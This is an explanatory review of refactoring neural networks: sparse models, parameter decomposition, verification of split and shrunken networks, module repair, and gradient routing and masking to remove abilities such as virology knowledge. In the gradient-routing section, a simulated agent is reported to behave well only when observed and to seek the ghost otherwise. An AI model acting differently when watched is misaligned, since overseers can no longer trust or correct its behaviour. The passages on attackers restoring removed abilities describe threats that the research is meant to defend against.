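Gao and colleagues haven't managed to continue this trend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even if they did, circuits for complicated behaviour could be enormous, and it took a day to read nine connections by hand.

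It may be possible to avoid this drawback by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translating layers, called bridges, between them. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A similar experiment with line endings had a weaker effect. The first result suggests that the two models represent quotation marks in related ways, but the researchers have so far tried the method only on simple behaviours in small models.

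*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that people can attach an explanation to a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used for comparison. It also makes the broader claim that a large fraction of all the weights has an explanation, but this includes the zeros, which are trivial to explain and make up nearly all the weights in a very sparse model.

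### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained model as it is and writes its weights as a sum of simple components. Saha and colleagues looked for better coordinates for a network's activity, and this method does something similar for its weights. Take the earlier example of two neurons that output a + b and a − b, where a measures loops in a digit and b measures slant. The table of weights that produces them is a sum of two simpler tables:

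| | Weight for a | Weight for b |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 = 1 + 0 | 1 = 0 + 1 |
| Second neuron | 1 = 1 + 0 | −1 = 0 + (−1) |

The first component handles loops and the second handles slant. For upright handwriting, b is zero, so we can delete the second component without changing the output. Each such component reads one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output, even if each pattern involves many neurons.

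There are endless ways to write a table as a sum, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a method that recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete language model. For every component c and every position in a text, a helper network estimates an importance g from 0 to 1. The method then tests what happens when it turns each component down to a strength anywhere between g and 1. Training minimises

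total loss = β₁ × (error under the worst settings found) + β₂ × (error under random settings) + β₃ × Σ gᵖ + β₄ × (frequency penalty) + β₅ × (size of the remainder)

The first two terms compare the model's predictions with the original's. The third favours explanations that need few components for each prediction. The remainder is the part of the original weights that the components do not capture.

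Even a simple component can combine two unrelated jobs, and the frequency penalty is meant to discourage this. For a component that is fully important at N positions, the penalty is proportional to N × log₂(1 + N). A component used at 1,000 positions has a penalty of about 9,970, while two components used at 500 positions each have a combined penalty of about 8,970. Splitting the component therefore lowers the penalty, provided that the model doesn't need both halves at once.

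Searching for the worst settings also prevents the mistake of treating components as unimportant because their effects cancel out. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only deleted them together would classify both as unimportant. But deleting just one changes the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues require the model to work under every combination of deletions and partial deletions, so both components count as important.

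### How much of a language model the components explain

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between words and numbers. It is nearly 500 times smaller than the larger of the two Qwen models that Meng and colleagues trained. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 main tables of weights into 38,912 components, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. The model needs 205 of these components at a typical position in a text.

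Many of these components respond to something people can recognise, such as punctuation or the word "it". Some also reveal structure that lists of neurons or attention heads would miss. For example, one pair of components makes the model attend to recent words through several heads in the same layer. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent words disappeared in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate. They also varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, and the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000, though they counted used components differently in this test. If the components were just a product of the method, a larger supply would probably produce more of them.

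The researchers compared the components' interpretability with that of other methods using intruder detection, in which a language model, rather than a person, tried to pick out the example that didn't belong. The components did about as well as transcoders, which are simpler substitutes trained to imitate parts of a network, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

The small number of components per prediction also makes the explanation look more complete than it is. The researchers ran the model with different selections of components and measured its loss in predicting text. They then found the point in the full model's original training when it had the same loss.

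| What was left running | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important components, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the components that supposedly matter, the model performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. Adding random amounts of the "unimportant" components improves it, so together they contribute something. Some combinations of deletions also make the model fail. A 20-step search for such combinations changed its predictions moderately, but a 160-step search made them almost unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable. Even so, someone who explains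 a prediction using only the components that supposedly matter could leave out parts that affect it.

These components are useful units for studying a model, but they aren't modules in the same sense as a module for the digit 5, because researchers can't run one alone and get an answer. Dividing a network may therefore make it easier to understand even when the parts don't work separately.

### Do experts correspond to recognisable concepts?

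A mixture of experts seems easier to interpret because the router's choices are visible. If it sends pictures of dogs to one expert and pictures of vehicles to another, people can at least see how it divides the work. Some mixtures are designed to be interpretable in this way. Golechha and colleagues describe one called MONET, in which each expert is meant to learn one type of input without anyone assigning the types.

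Some evidence suggests that ordinary routers divide inputs informatively. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a small image classifier with a learned router and four experts. The mutual information between expert and class was 0.50, or 36% of the maximum, compared with 3% or 4% for clustered networks without a router. Rossigneux and Haroun's own competing modules, which need no router, reached 46%. With 16 experts, the router's choices were still informative, at 32% of the maximum, but accuracy fell from 57.6% to 51.0%.

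However, this measure doesn't show that an expert represents a concept, because an expert that always received the same 25 unrelated classes would score as well as one that received all the animals. The robustness experiments also give reason to doubt that experts always have distinct roles, since some experts seemed to duplicate each other and some routers left most experts nearly unused. These results all come from image models, so they are weak evidence about language models, where a router may choose different experts for each fragment of a word.

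Rossigneux and Haroun think the main promise of modular training is recovering whole circuits, meaning chains of modules that carry out a particular computation from layer to layer. They divided only a few layers, so they don't claim to have recovered a complete circuit. In a preliminary experiment with four modules in one layer and eight in the next, they saw signs that such chains might form. But even a reliable chain would only show which modules a picture of a dog passes through, and someone would still have to work out what each module does.

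## Does refactoring make a network easier to verify?

Refactoring a network can let a verifier prove a property that it couldn't prove before. The best evidence for this comes from networks that researchers made smaller rather than split into modules.

An attack that fails shows only that one search found no harmful input. A verifier tries to prove that no such input exists. Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, state what it has to prove in this form:

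for every input x that meets the input condition, the output N(x) meets the output condition

For a network that steers a car, the input condition might be that every pixel value is within 2 of its value in a given photograph, and the output condition might be that the steering angle is within 10 degrees of the correct angle. The verifier can prove the property, find an input that violates it, or stop without an answer.

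### Why proofs are expensive

Much of the difficulty comes from neurons that switch off, giving zero, when their weighted sum is negative. If a neuron is always on or always off across the input range, the verifier can treat it as plain arithmetic. If it is on for some inputs and off for others, the verifier has to estimate its output or consider both cases.

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

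y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate gives an upper bound of 2 for y, which is too high to prove this. The estimate doesn't account for the two neurons never being on together. If the verifier treats positive and negative x separately, only one neuron is on in each case, so y is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

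Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 can produce about a million cases and 40 about a trillion. Modern verifiers avoid most of these by splitting only where their estimate is too loose, a method called branch and bound. *CLIP-and-Verify* (2025) reports that better estimates removed 96% of the remaining cases on some problems, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

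How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how it computes its answers as well as on what the answers are. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool called Relusplitter that makes verification harder by refactoring a network in the strict sense. It keeps the outputs the same but increases the number of undecided neurons. For example, if a neuron's output z always lies between 1 and 3, one could replace it with 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z), which has the same value but introduces two undecided neurons.

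### Shrinking a network until the proof succeeds

Shriver and colleagues built a tool, R4V, that changes a network's architecture to make it easier to verify. It can drop layers, scale them down to a chosen fraction of their neurons, or linearise residual blocks. Linearising removes the shortcut that adds a residual block's input to its output, because many verifiers at the time couldn't handle these shortcuts. R4V then uses distillation to train the new network to approximate the original's outputs. It doesn't create modules, so the results show how much accuracy a network loses when it is made small enough to verify, rather than when it is divided into modules.

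The main test used DAVE-2, a network that computes a steering angle from a picture of the road. Shriver and colleagues generated 10 properties of the kind described above, each based on a test image. On the original network, the verifier Neurify ran for about 20,000 seconds per property and reached no answer on any of them. The error in this table is the mean squared difference from the original network's steering angle.

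| Layers dropped | Neurons | Error | Result for the 10 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | No answers |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | All proved, in just under three hours each |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | Six proved, four without an answer |
| Three convolutional | 74,045 | 0.008 | About 5,000 seconds each |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | All proved, in under three hours each |
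| Five convolutional, one fully connected | 161 | 0.062 | About 30 seconds each |

(The rounded times imply that the network with 74,045 neurons was four times as fast to verify as the original. Elsewhere the paper gives a factor of 6.3.)

The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Dropping two fully connected layers removed only 1.5% of the neurons, yet it let the verifier prove all 10 properties it had failed to prove before. Dropping two convolutional layers removed almost four times as many neurons and left four properties undecided. This may be because each neuron in a fully connected layer combines uncertain values from the whole previous layer, so loose estimates build up quickly. Three of the 16 smaller networks that Shriver and colleagues tried met both of their limits, which were an error below 0.01 and an answer on every property within three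 hours.

The smallest networks show how little such a proof can mean. If the angles are in radians, an error of 0.003 is a typical difference of about 3 degrees from the original, 0.008 is about 5 degrees, and 0.062 is about 14. An even smaller network with 11 neurons also had an error of 0.062, as did a larger one without convolutional layers. All three would have about the same error if they had learned to ignore the image and give roughly the average steering angle. Such a network is perfectly robust because no change to the image affects it. It would also pass all 10 checks if the car was driving nearly straight in the 10 images, and the 11-neuron network did pass them all within seconds.

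The results were weaker for DroNet, a network with over 475,000 neurons that steers a drone and estimates the risk of a collision. The verifier Planet couldn't prove or disprove any of 20 properties, with 24 hours for each. After Shriver and colleagues removed layers and shrank the input image from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10, Planet proved one property and disproved two. With a larger input and a different verifier, ERAN, they report eight properties as true and 12 as false. But ERAN computes a range that may be wider than the network's true range of outputs, so it may have failed to prove some of the 12 rather than disproved them.

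Distillation took about 11 hours per network, so trying 16 architectures meant roughly 176 hours of training. Shriver and colleagues suggest training each candidate briefly at first, then continuing with the promising ones.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2019. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 25 test sets that year. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both times, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write it over two months, came second with 3,108.

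The table shows the winner's results on some of the 2026 test sets.

| Networks | Weights | Checks | Proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ResNets, 100 classes of small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers, 10 classes of small photographs | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
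| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Size again explains only part of the difference. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but some of its checks change only one pixel. The transformers have two or three layers, and their checks let each pixel change by only one brightness level out of 255. These percentages aren't typical of all inputs, because the people who built the ResNet and transformer sets removed the easiest checks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, but these are hard to trust because ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other sets, and the transformer set has few known violations that would expose a false proof. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign readers, which come closest of these networks to doing a safety-critical task in a car.

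Engineers may therefore have less need to shrink a network than they did in 2019. A verifier that can handle VGG16 might also handle the original DAVE-2, which the 2026 competition didn't include. Memory is still a limit. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the proof and leaving the network as it is. In outline, the verifier proves that the output of one part of the network stays within some range, then proves that the next part behaves correctly for everything in that range. If the range is too wide for the second proof, the verifier refines it. This offers one of the hoped-for benefits of modules without changing the network's answers.

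### An aircraft controller made of 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Its neural version consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. It selects the network to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers divided into nine steps.

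Researchers wrote 10 properties for these networks in 2017. One forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. Early verifiers took between seconds and days per check, and some checks never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check, many in a few seconds. In a quarter of the checks, the network violated the property.

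The small size of the networks surely helped, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the split, because Ladner and colleagues don't compare the networks with one large network trained for the whole task. The split does have one clear advantage for verification. Both quantities that determine which network runs are available beforehand, so the verifier can ignore the choice of network. A property of a single advisory holds for the whole system if it holds for all 45 networks, but proving it for one network doesn't prove it for the other 44.

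None of these proofs cover the switch from one network to the next. The previous advisory helps select the network, so every change of advice leads to a different one. Suppose one network's advisory is a strong left turn and, a moment later, the next network's is a strong right turn for nearly the same positions. Each advisory could satisfy every property proved for its own network, yet the aircraft would swing back and forth. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover both networks, the rule for switching between them, and the aircraft's movement between advisories. The switching rule also has to handle times that fall between two of the nine steps.

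A model is harder to verify when the switch depends on a network's own output. Some database software uses a tree of networks to predict where a record is stored, and the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Ladner and colleagues include a test set based on such a tree, but many verifiers couldn't handle the switch, so the test set's developers trained one larger network to make the whole prediction. Merging the modules made the model easier to verify here. The router in a mixture of experts is a similar switch.

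### Which network does a proof cover?

A proof about a refactored network applies only to that network. It doesn't extend to the original even if the two differ little on average, because they can still differ greatly on some inputs. The original DAVE-2 might swerve on an image for which the smaller network provably steers within 10 degrees. For the proof to apply to the car, the engineer has to install the smaller network and repeat any tests that the original had passed.

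A second proof could close this gap. Suppose a verifier proves that, for every image in the range, the smaller network steers within 7 degrees of the right angle and the two networks differ by at most 3 degrees. The original then stays within 10 degrees. The standard format for stating properties has allowed more than one network since 2026, so engineers can now use it to state a limit on how far two networks differ. But to prove that the limit holds, the verifier must analyse the original network too, which the refactoring was meant to avoid.

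Even a proof about the right network can fail in practice. Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input very close to the limit may pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network. Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

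### From modules to the whole model

Class-wise modules look promising because they could leave far fewer cases to check. Suppose a network has 40 undecided neurons and each of its ten modules has 20. In the worst case, the whole network has about a trillion cases, compared with about 10 million for the ten modules together.

But a proof about the composed model must also cover the rule that combines the modules. In Lee and colleagues' composed model, the class with the highest score wins. To prove that the answer is always 5 for some range of images, it is enough to show that the lowest possible score from the module for 5 is above the highest possible score from any other module. If the module for 5 always scores at least 2.0 on those images and no other module exceeds 1.8, ten separate proofs, one per module, suffice.

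If the module for 6 can reach 2.2, analysing the modules separately isn't enough to prove the composed model correct. The model may still be correct, since the module for 6 might reach 2.2 only on images where the module for 5 scores 2.8. To find out, the verifier has to analyse the two modules together, and their 40 undecided neurons again produce about a trillion cases. If all nine rivals needed joint analysis, the proof could take more computation than verifying the original network.

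Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that decomposition "significantly improves the scalability of neural network analysis" in settings related to verification. But they report no verification experiment and leave the usefulness of modules for verification to future work. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that the effort of verification should depend on module size if engineers can verify the modules independently. The example with the modules for 5 and 6 shows that this condition can fail.

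Their contract between the original and the composed model can't substitute for a proof, because it allows some answers to change and relies on a sample of inputs, while a proof has to hold for every input in the range. The size of their modules is also a problem, because even half of their language model has millions of weights, and the best verifier of 2026 left 77 of 200 checks unsettled on transformers with about 70,000 weights.

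Modules that run one after another suit an older method called assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies to systems that combine neural networks with other parts. The simplest rule has two steps:

1. Prove that one part satisfies property P whenever assumption A holds.
2. Prove that the other part always makes A true.

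The two parts together then satisfy P. In the bank's cheque reader, the assumption A could be that every image passed to the digit reader contains one whole digit, at most two pixels off centre. It is hard to find an assumption strong enough for the first proof and weak enough for the second. A is also hard to write down here, because nobody can state "contains one whole digit" as a condition on pixels.

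*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from the safety property of the whole system, such as a car staying in its lane, and derives what the network must do to ensure it. Its Vehicle language then turns this requirement into a training objective, a query for a neural network verifier, and an assumption in the proof about the rest of the system. A proof about the network would then help prove that the car is safe. The 10 proofs about DAVE-2 don't do this because each covers only tiny changes to one image. Such a requirement is much easier to write for a controller like ACAS Xu, which takes five numbers as input, than for a network that has to recognise a lane in any picture of a road.

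## Can a fault or a dangerous ability be removed by changing one module?

Replacing one module can help a network recognise a class it previously recognised very badly, but if the fault is mild, the swap often makes the whole classifier slightly worse. Deleting a dangerous ability works best if developers reserve a place for it in the network before training starts. Researchers have done this in small language models, and restoring the deleted knowledge took about as much text as teaching it to a model that had never read about the subject.

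### Swapping one digit

For each collection of images, Pan and Rajan replaced one of the ten modules in their smallest network with the module for the same class from their four-layer network. They did this for every class in turn. The four-layer networks are more accurate, so one might expect most swaps to help.

| Images | Ten original modules | Network that supplied the new module | After one swap, range | After one swap, average |
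|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.90% | 96.79% | 92.26–95.11% | 94.13% |
| Clothing | 85.93% | 87.79% | 84.10–85.98% | 85.50% |
| Japanese characters | 76.03% | 83.63% | 73.74–76.90% | 75.15% |
| Letters | 89.01% | 91.88% | 85.57–89.36% | 87.65% |

Only seven of the 40 swaps raised accuracy. Pan and Rajan report 10 and an average drop of 0.76 points, but the accuracies they print give seven and an average drop of 0.86 points. Replacing the digit 3 did the most harm, raising the number of misread images from 510 to 774 out of 10,000.

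A better module can cause new errors because its scores compete with those of the other nine. If a new module for 3 tends to give higher scores than the old one, some 5s and 8s will be classified as 3s, and if it tends to give lower scores, some 3s will be classified as other digits. Either can happen even if the new module separates 3s from other digits well by itself, because the two networks learned their scales of confidence separately.

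Swapping the module for 3 can do only limited damage, because the other nine scores stay the same. The new answer is either 3 or whichever other digit already scored highest, so the swap can change an answer to or from 3 but can't change a 5 into an 8. An engineer therefore knows which answers to recheck.

Replacement worked much better on a serious fault. Pan and Rajan trained a digit network on 6,000 images of each digit except 5, for which they used only 500. It scored 96.82%. After they split it and replaced the module for 5 with one from the four-layer network, the composed model scored 98.66%, classifying 184 more test images correctly. Only about 900 of the test images are 5s, so the faulty network had probably misclassified a large share of them. This was a single repair of a fault the researchers had created themselves, but engineers would want a spare module for this kind of fault.

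### Patching weak image classifiers

Qi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, tested repair on a larger scale with modules from CNNSplitter. They don't split the weak network at all. They run it alongside one module from a stronger network and replace the weak network's score for the faulty class with the module's score. Since one network's scores may always be larger than another's, they first rescale the module's score:

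new score = (score − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores that the module gives to training images of its own class. They convert the weak network's scores to probabilities.

Qi and colleagues built 90 weak classifiers. Some were too simple for the task, some were stopped early in training, and some were overfitted, meaning they had learned their training images too closely to do well on new ones. Each shared only one class with the strong network, so the strong network couldn't replace it. (They say developers should just use the strong network if it recognises every class better.) The patch raised precision, the share of images labelled as the shared class that really belong to it, by an average of 12.54 percentage points. It raised recall, the share of that class's images that the classifier recognises, by 2.14 points, and accuracy on the other classes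 by 1.18 points. It also increased memory use from about 1.7 to 2.6 gigabytes.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* that modules from GradSplitter did better. The table shows their average results for each type of weak classifier, in percentage points.

| Weak classifier | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on other classes |
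|---|---|---|---|
| Too simple | +11.1 | −1.9 | +1.6 |
| Stopped early | +25.4 | +17.5 | +2.6 |
| Overfitted | +14.9 | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| All | +17.1 | +5.0 | +1.9 |

The average gain in recall comes entirely from the classifiers whose training was stopped early. The other patched classifiers recognised slightly fewer images of the class the patch was meant to improve. If that class were "pedestrian", they would miss more pedestrians but raise fewer false alarms.

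A patch that only lowered the class's scores would produce the same pattern. Precision would usually rise, recall would fall, and accuracy on other classes could only improve, because a lower score for "cat" can't make a correct answer of "ship" wrong. The rescaling may lower scores in this way. A typical cat image gets a score near the middle of the module's range, say 0.5, and is then misclassified if the weak network gives another class a probability of 0.6. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the modules come from much better networks, but these averages don't show how much.

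### Training a layer to reconcile the scores

MODA deals with mismatched scores by adding a small calibration layer, which takes all the scores and learns to adjust them. The weak network and the new module stay frozen while this layer trains for three to five passes over the weak network's training images. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* reports tests of 40 repairs of a small classifier called LeNet5, using modules from VGG16 and ResNet18.

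Accuracy on the repaired class rose in 38 of the 40 cases. In the other two it was already about 95% and fell by less than a point. The developers report average gains of 12.04 points for the repaired class and 3.52 points for the others, but these figures match only the 20 cases with CIFAR10 photographs. Over all 40 cases, including house numbers, the averages are about 7.5 and 2.0 points. With the same modules, CNNSplitter's rescaling rule improved the repaired class in only 16 cases and left that class's average accuracy almost unchanged. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in combining the scores, not in the quality of the modules.

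Some of the gains may also come from the calibration layer rather than the new module. Accuracy on the other classes of photographs rose by an average of 6.8 points in classifiers stopped early and by 0.3 points in overfitted ones. MODA's developers attribute such gains mainly to images that the weak network had wrongly assigned to the repaired class. But a network stopped early would probably benefit from any further training, and the developers did not train a calibration layer without a new module for comparison.

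Calibration also removes the guarantee that only answers involving the replaced class can change. The calibration layer mixes all the scores, so repairing the "cat" module could change an answer from "ship" to "truck", and the engineer has to test every class again.

### Gradient routing

Someone who wants to remove an ability has no use for a better module. They need to know where the ability is, and in an ordinary network it may be in many places. Cloud and colleagues therefore use gradient routing to decide beforehand where the network will learn it. For language models they do this in three steps:

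1. Expand: add new neurons to certain layers.
2. Route: train the network from scratch, but on selected words in texts about the unwanted subject, make the original neurons in those layers learn much more slowly than the new ones, or even unlearn.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights that learned from children's stories. They treated the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. They compared gradient routing with data filtering, which leaves the unwanted stories out of training, and with RMU, which further trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals on the unwanted subject.

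When all the unwanted stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after accounting for the damage gradient routing did to the model's general ability. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering or RMU did. However, it also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

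Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption. Once the new neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones. The network then makes fewer errors on those stories, so training does less to teach its other neurons about forests. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal signal, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position.

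Cloud and colleagues' largest test used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words or word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by even more, 1.939, on general text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and for 20 steps on two of the biology texts, to see how much of its performance would return. Afterwards the loss was still 0.182 higher on the biology texts and 0.032 higher on general text, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the right next word was about 17% lower on biology and 3% lower on general text. The effect is selective and goes beyond the 20 routed words, but it is too small to say that the model has lost its knowledge of virology.

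Cloud and colleagues also removed a behaviour. They wanted a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid to walk to a diamond rather than a ghost. The trainers could see which one it reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when they would see. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when observed and to seek out nearby ghosts when not. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the observed cases to separate diamond and ghost modules, then used only the diamond module after training. With 5% of outcomes observed, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many outcomes observed. The task is tiny, but it resembles alignment researchers' fear that an AI system will behave well only when observed.

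### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version with researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a language model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In every block of the network they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. Training then treated the articles in three ways:

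- For articles that Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology, the whole network makes its prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- All remaining articles train the whole network normally.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and the other without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

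| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |
| Filtering out biology | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Filtering out all four subjects | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |

Elsewhere, the paper puts the masked model's loss of general knowledge at 6%. The filtered models gained general knowledge because the time saved by filtering was used to train them on other articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge. It harmed neighbouring subjects less than the broad filter did, but much more than the narrow one did.

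Part of the model's weakness in biology predated the deletion. The masked model was already only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 85% less training, because so few of its weights could learn from biology articles. Developers might want to keep the complete model for trusted biologists and release the version left after the deletion, but in this form even the complete model is weak at biology. Looser masking made the complete model considerably better at biology and still allowed strong removal.

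### How quickly does the ability return?

Shilov and colleagues then retrained all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other text until the model was as good at biology as one trained on everything.

| Model | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out all four subjects | 92 million tokens |
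| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Restoring the masked model took about two thirds as many tokens as the original training set had on biology, which was about 137 million. Part of this resistance may come from the model's weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a narrowly filtered model of equal general ability, the two recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

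If masking is only about as hard to undo as filtering and reduces general ability more, developers need another reason to choose it. Shilov and colleagues argue for it because labels are unreliable. They cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the harmful documents, but more than half of what it removes is harmless. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish by masking. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

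The share that leaked through also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. That is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is far smaller than those with hundreds of billions of weights. In a test with only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, masking reduced performance more than it had on Wikipedia. The final model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

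### Are abilities too spread out to remove?

The main objection to deleting a module is that an ability isn't confined to one place and a network can rebuild it from whatever remains. For networks with ordinary training, the evidence mostly supports this. The network that Csordás and colleagues trained to add two pairs of numbers learned addition twice. Retraining restored the ability that RMU had removed with a seventh of the text that the masked model needed. Even when Meng and colleagues trained domain modules into existing language models, deleting a module left the model not much worse at that domain than an ordinary one.

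Selective gradient masking shows that the spreading can be avoided, at least for a broad subject in a small model. Retraining didn't recover the biology knowledge much faster than in the filtered models, which suggests that other weights had kept little of it.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, give more direct evidence that spreading causes the trouble. They trained six models like Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, using masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. More masking made the models' internal signals for biology and other subjects more distinct. They then left the reserved weights in place and applied three standard removal methods that don't use information about how the models were trained. Under two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much general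 ability as the ordinary one for the same rise in biology loss. Under the third, they lost about three quarters as much, and the differences were within the margin of error. Masking may have changed other things about the models, and Wybitul and colleagues didn't test how quickly the biology knowledge returned.

Separation can't solve the problem when the dangerous ability depends on useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon. Removing all of it would make a model useless to doctors, while removing only the facts specific to weapons might leave enough to work out the rest. The masked model's 38% loss in medicine, chemistry and environment shows how much useful ability even an imperfect separation can remove.

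These experiments can't show whether a capable model would work out the missing facts. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. A larger model also learns from fewer examples, so retraining it could take far fewer than 92 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could also skip retraining and paste the missing information into the prompt, as researchers have already done with filtered models. They recommend masking only as one safeguard among several.

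## When does modularity help or harm reliability in safety-critical systems?

Most evidence on modularity in safety-critical systems comes from systems that engineers built from separate components, such as a car with one network that detects objects and another that plans a path. None of the studies below involved a vehicle controlled by a network that was split after training.

Some of these lessons apply to split networks. Any system with several parts needs a rule for combining their outputs, and that rule can fail even if every part works. Parts can also share faults, and modules cut from one network probably share more of them than separately built components do, because they inherit the same weights and training data. Other lessons don't apply because the systems are built differently. A car's camera and radar pick up different physical signals, while ten digit modules all receive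 the same image. In a pipeline, each part depends on the one before it, but class-wise modules run side by side, so one module's error is never passed to another.

### Three ways to build a driving system

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a review of driving systems, divides the modular design into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The perception module might output a list of objects and their positions, which the planner uses to work out a path. An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Hybrids keep recognisable modules but may train them together, so that planning errors also adjust the perception weights. Researchers often call these jointly trained hybrids end-to-end too. Kapse also complains that there are no standard benchmarks for comparing the designs.

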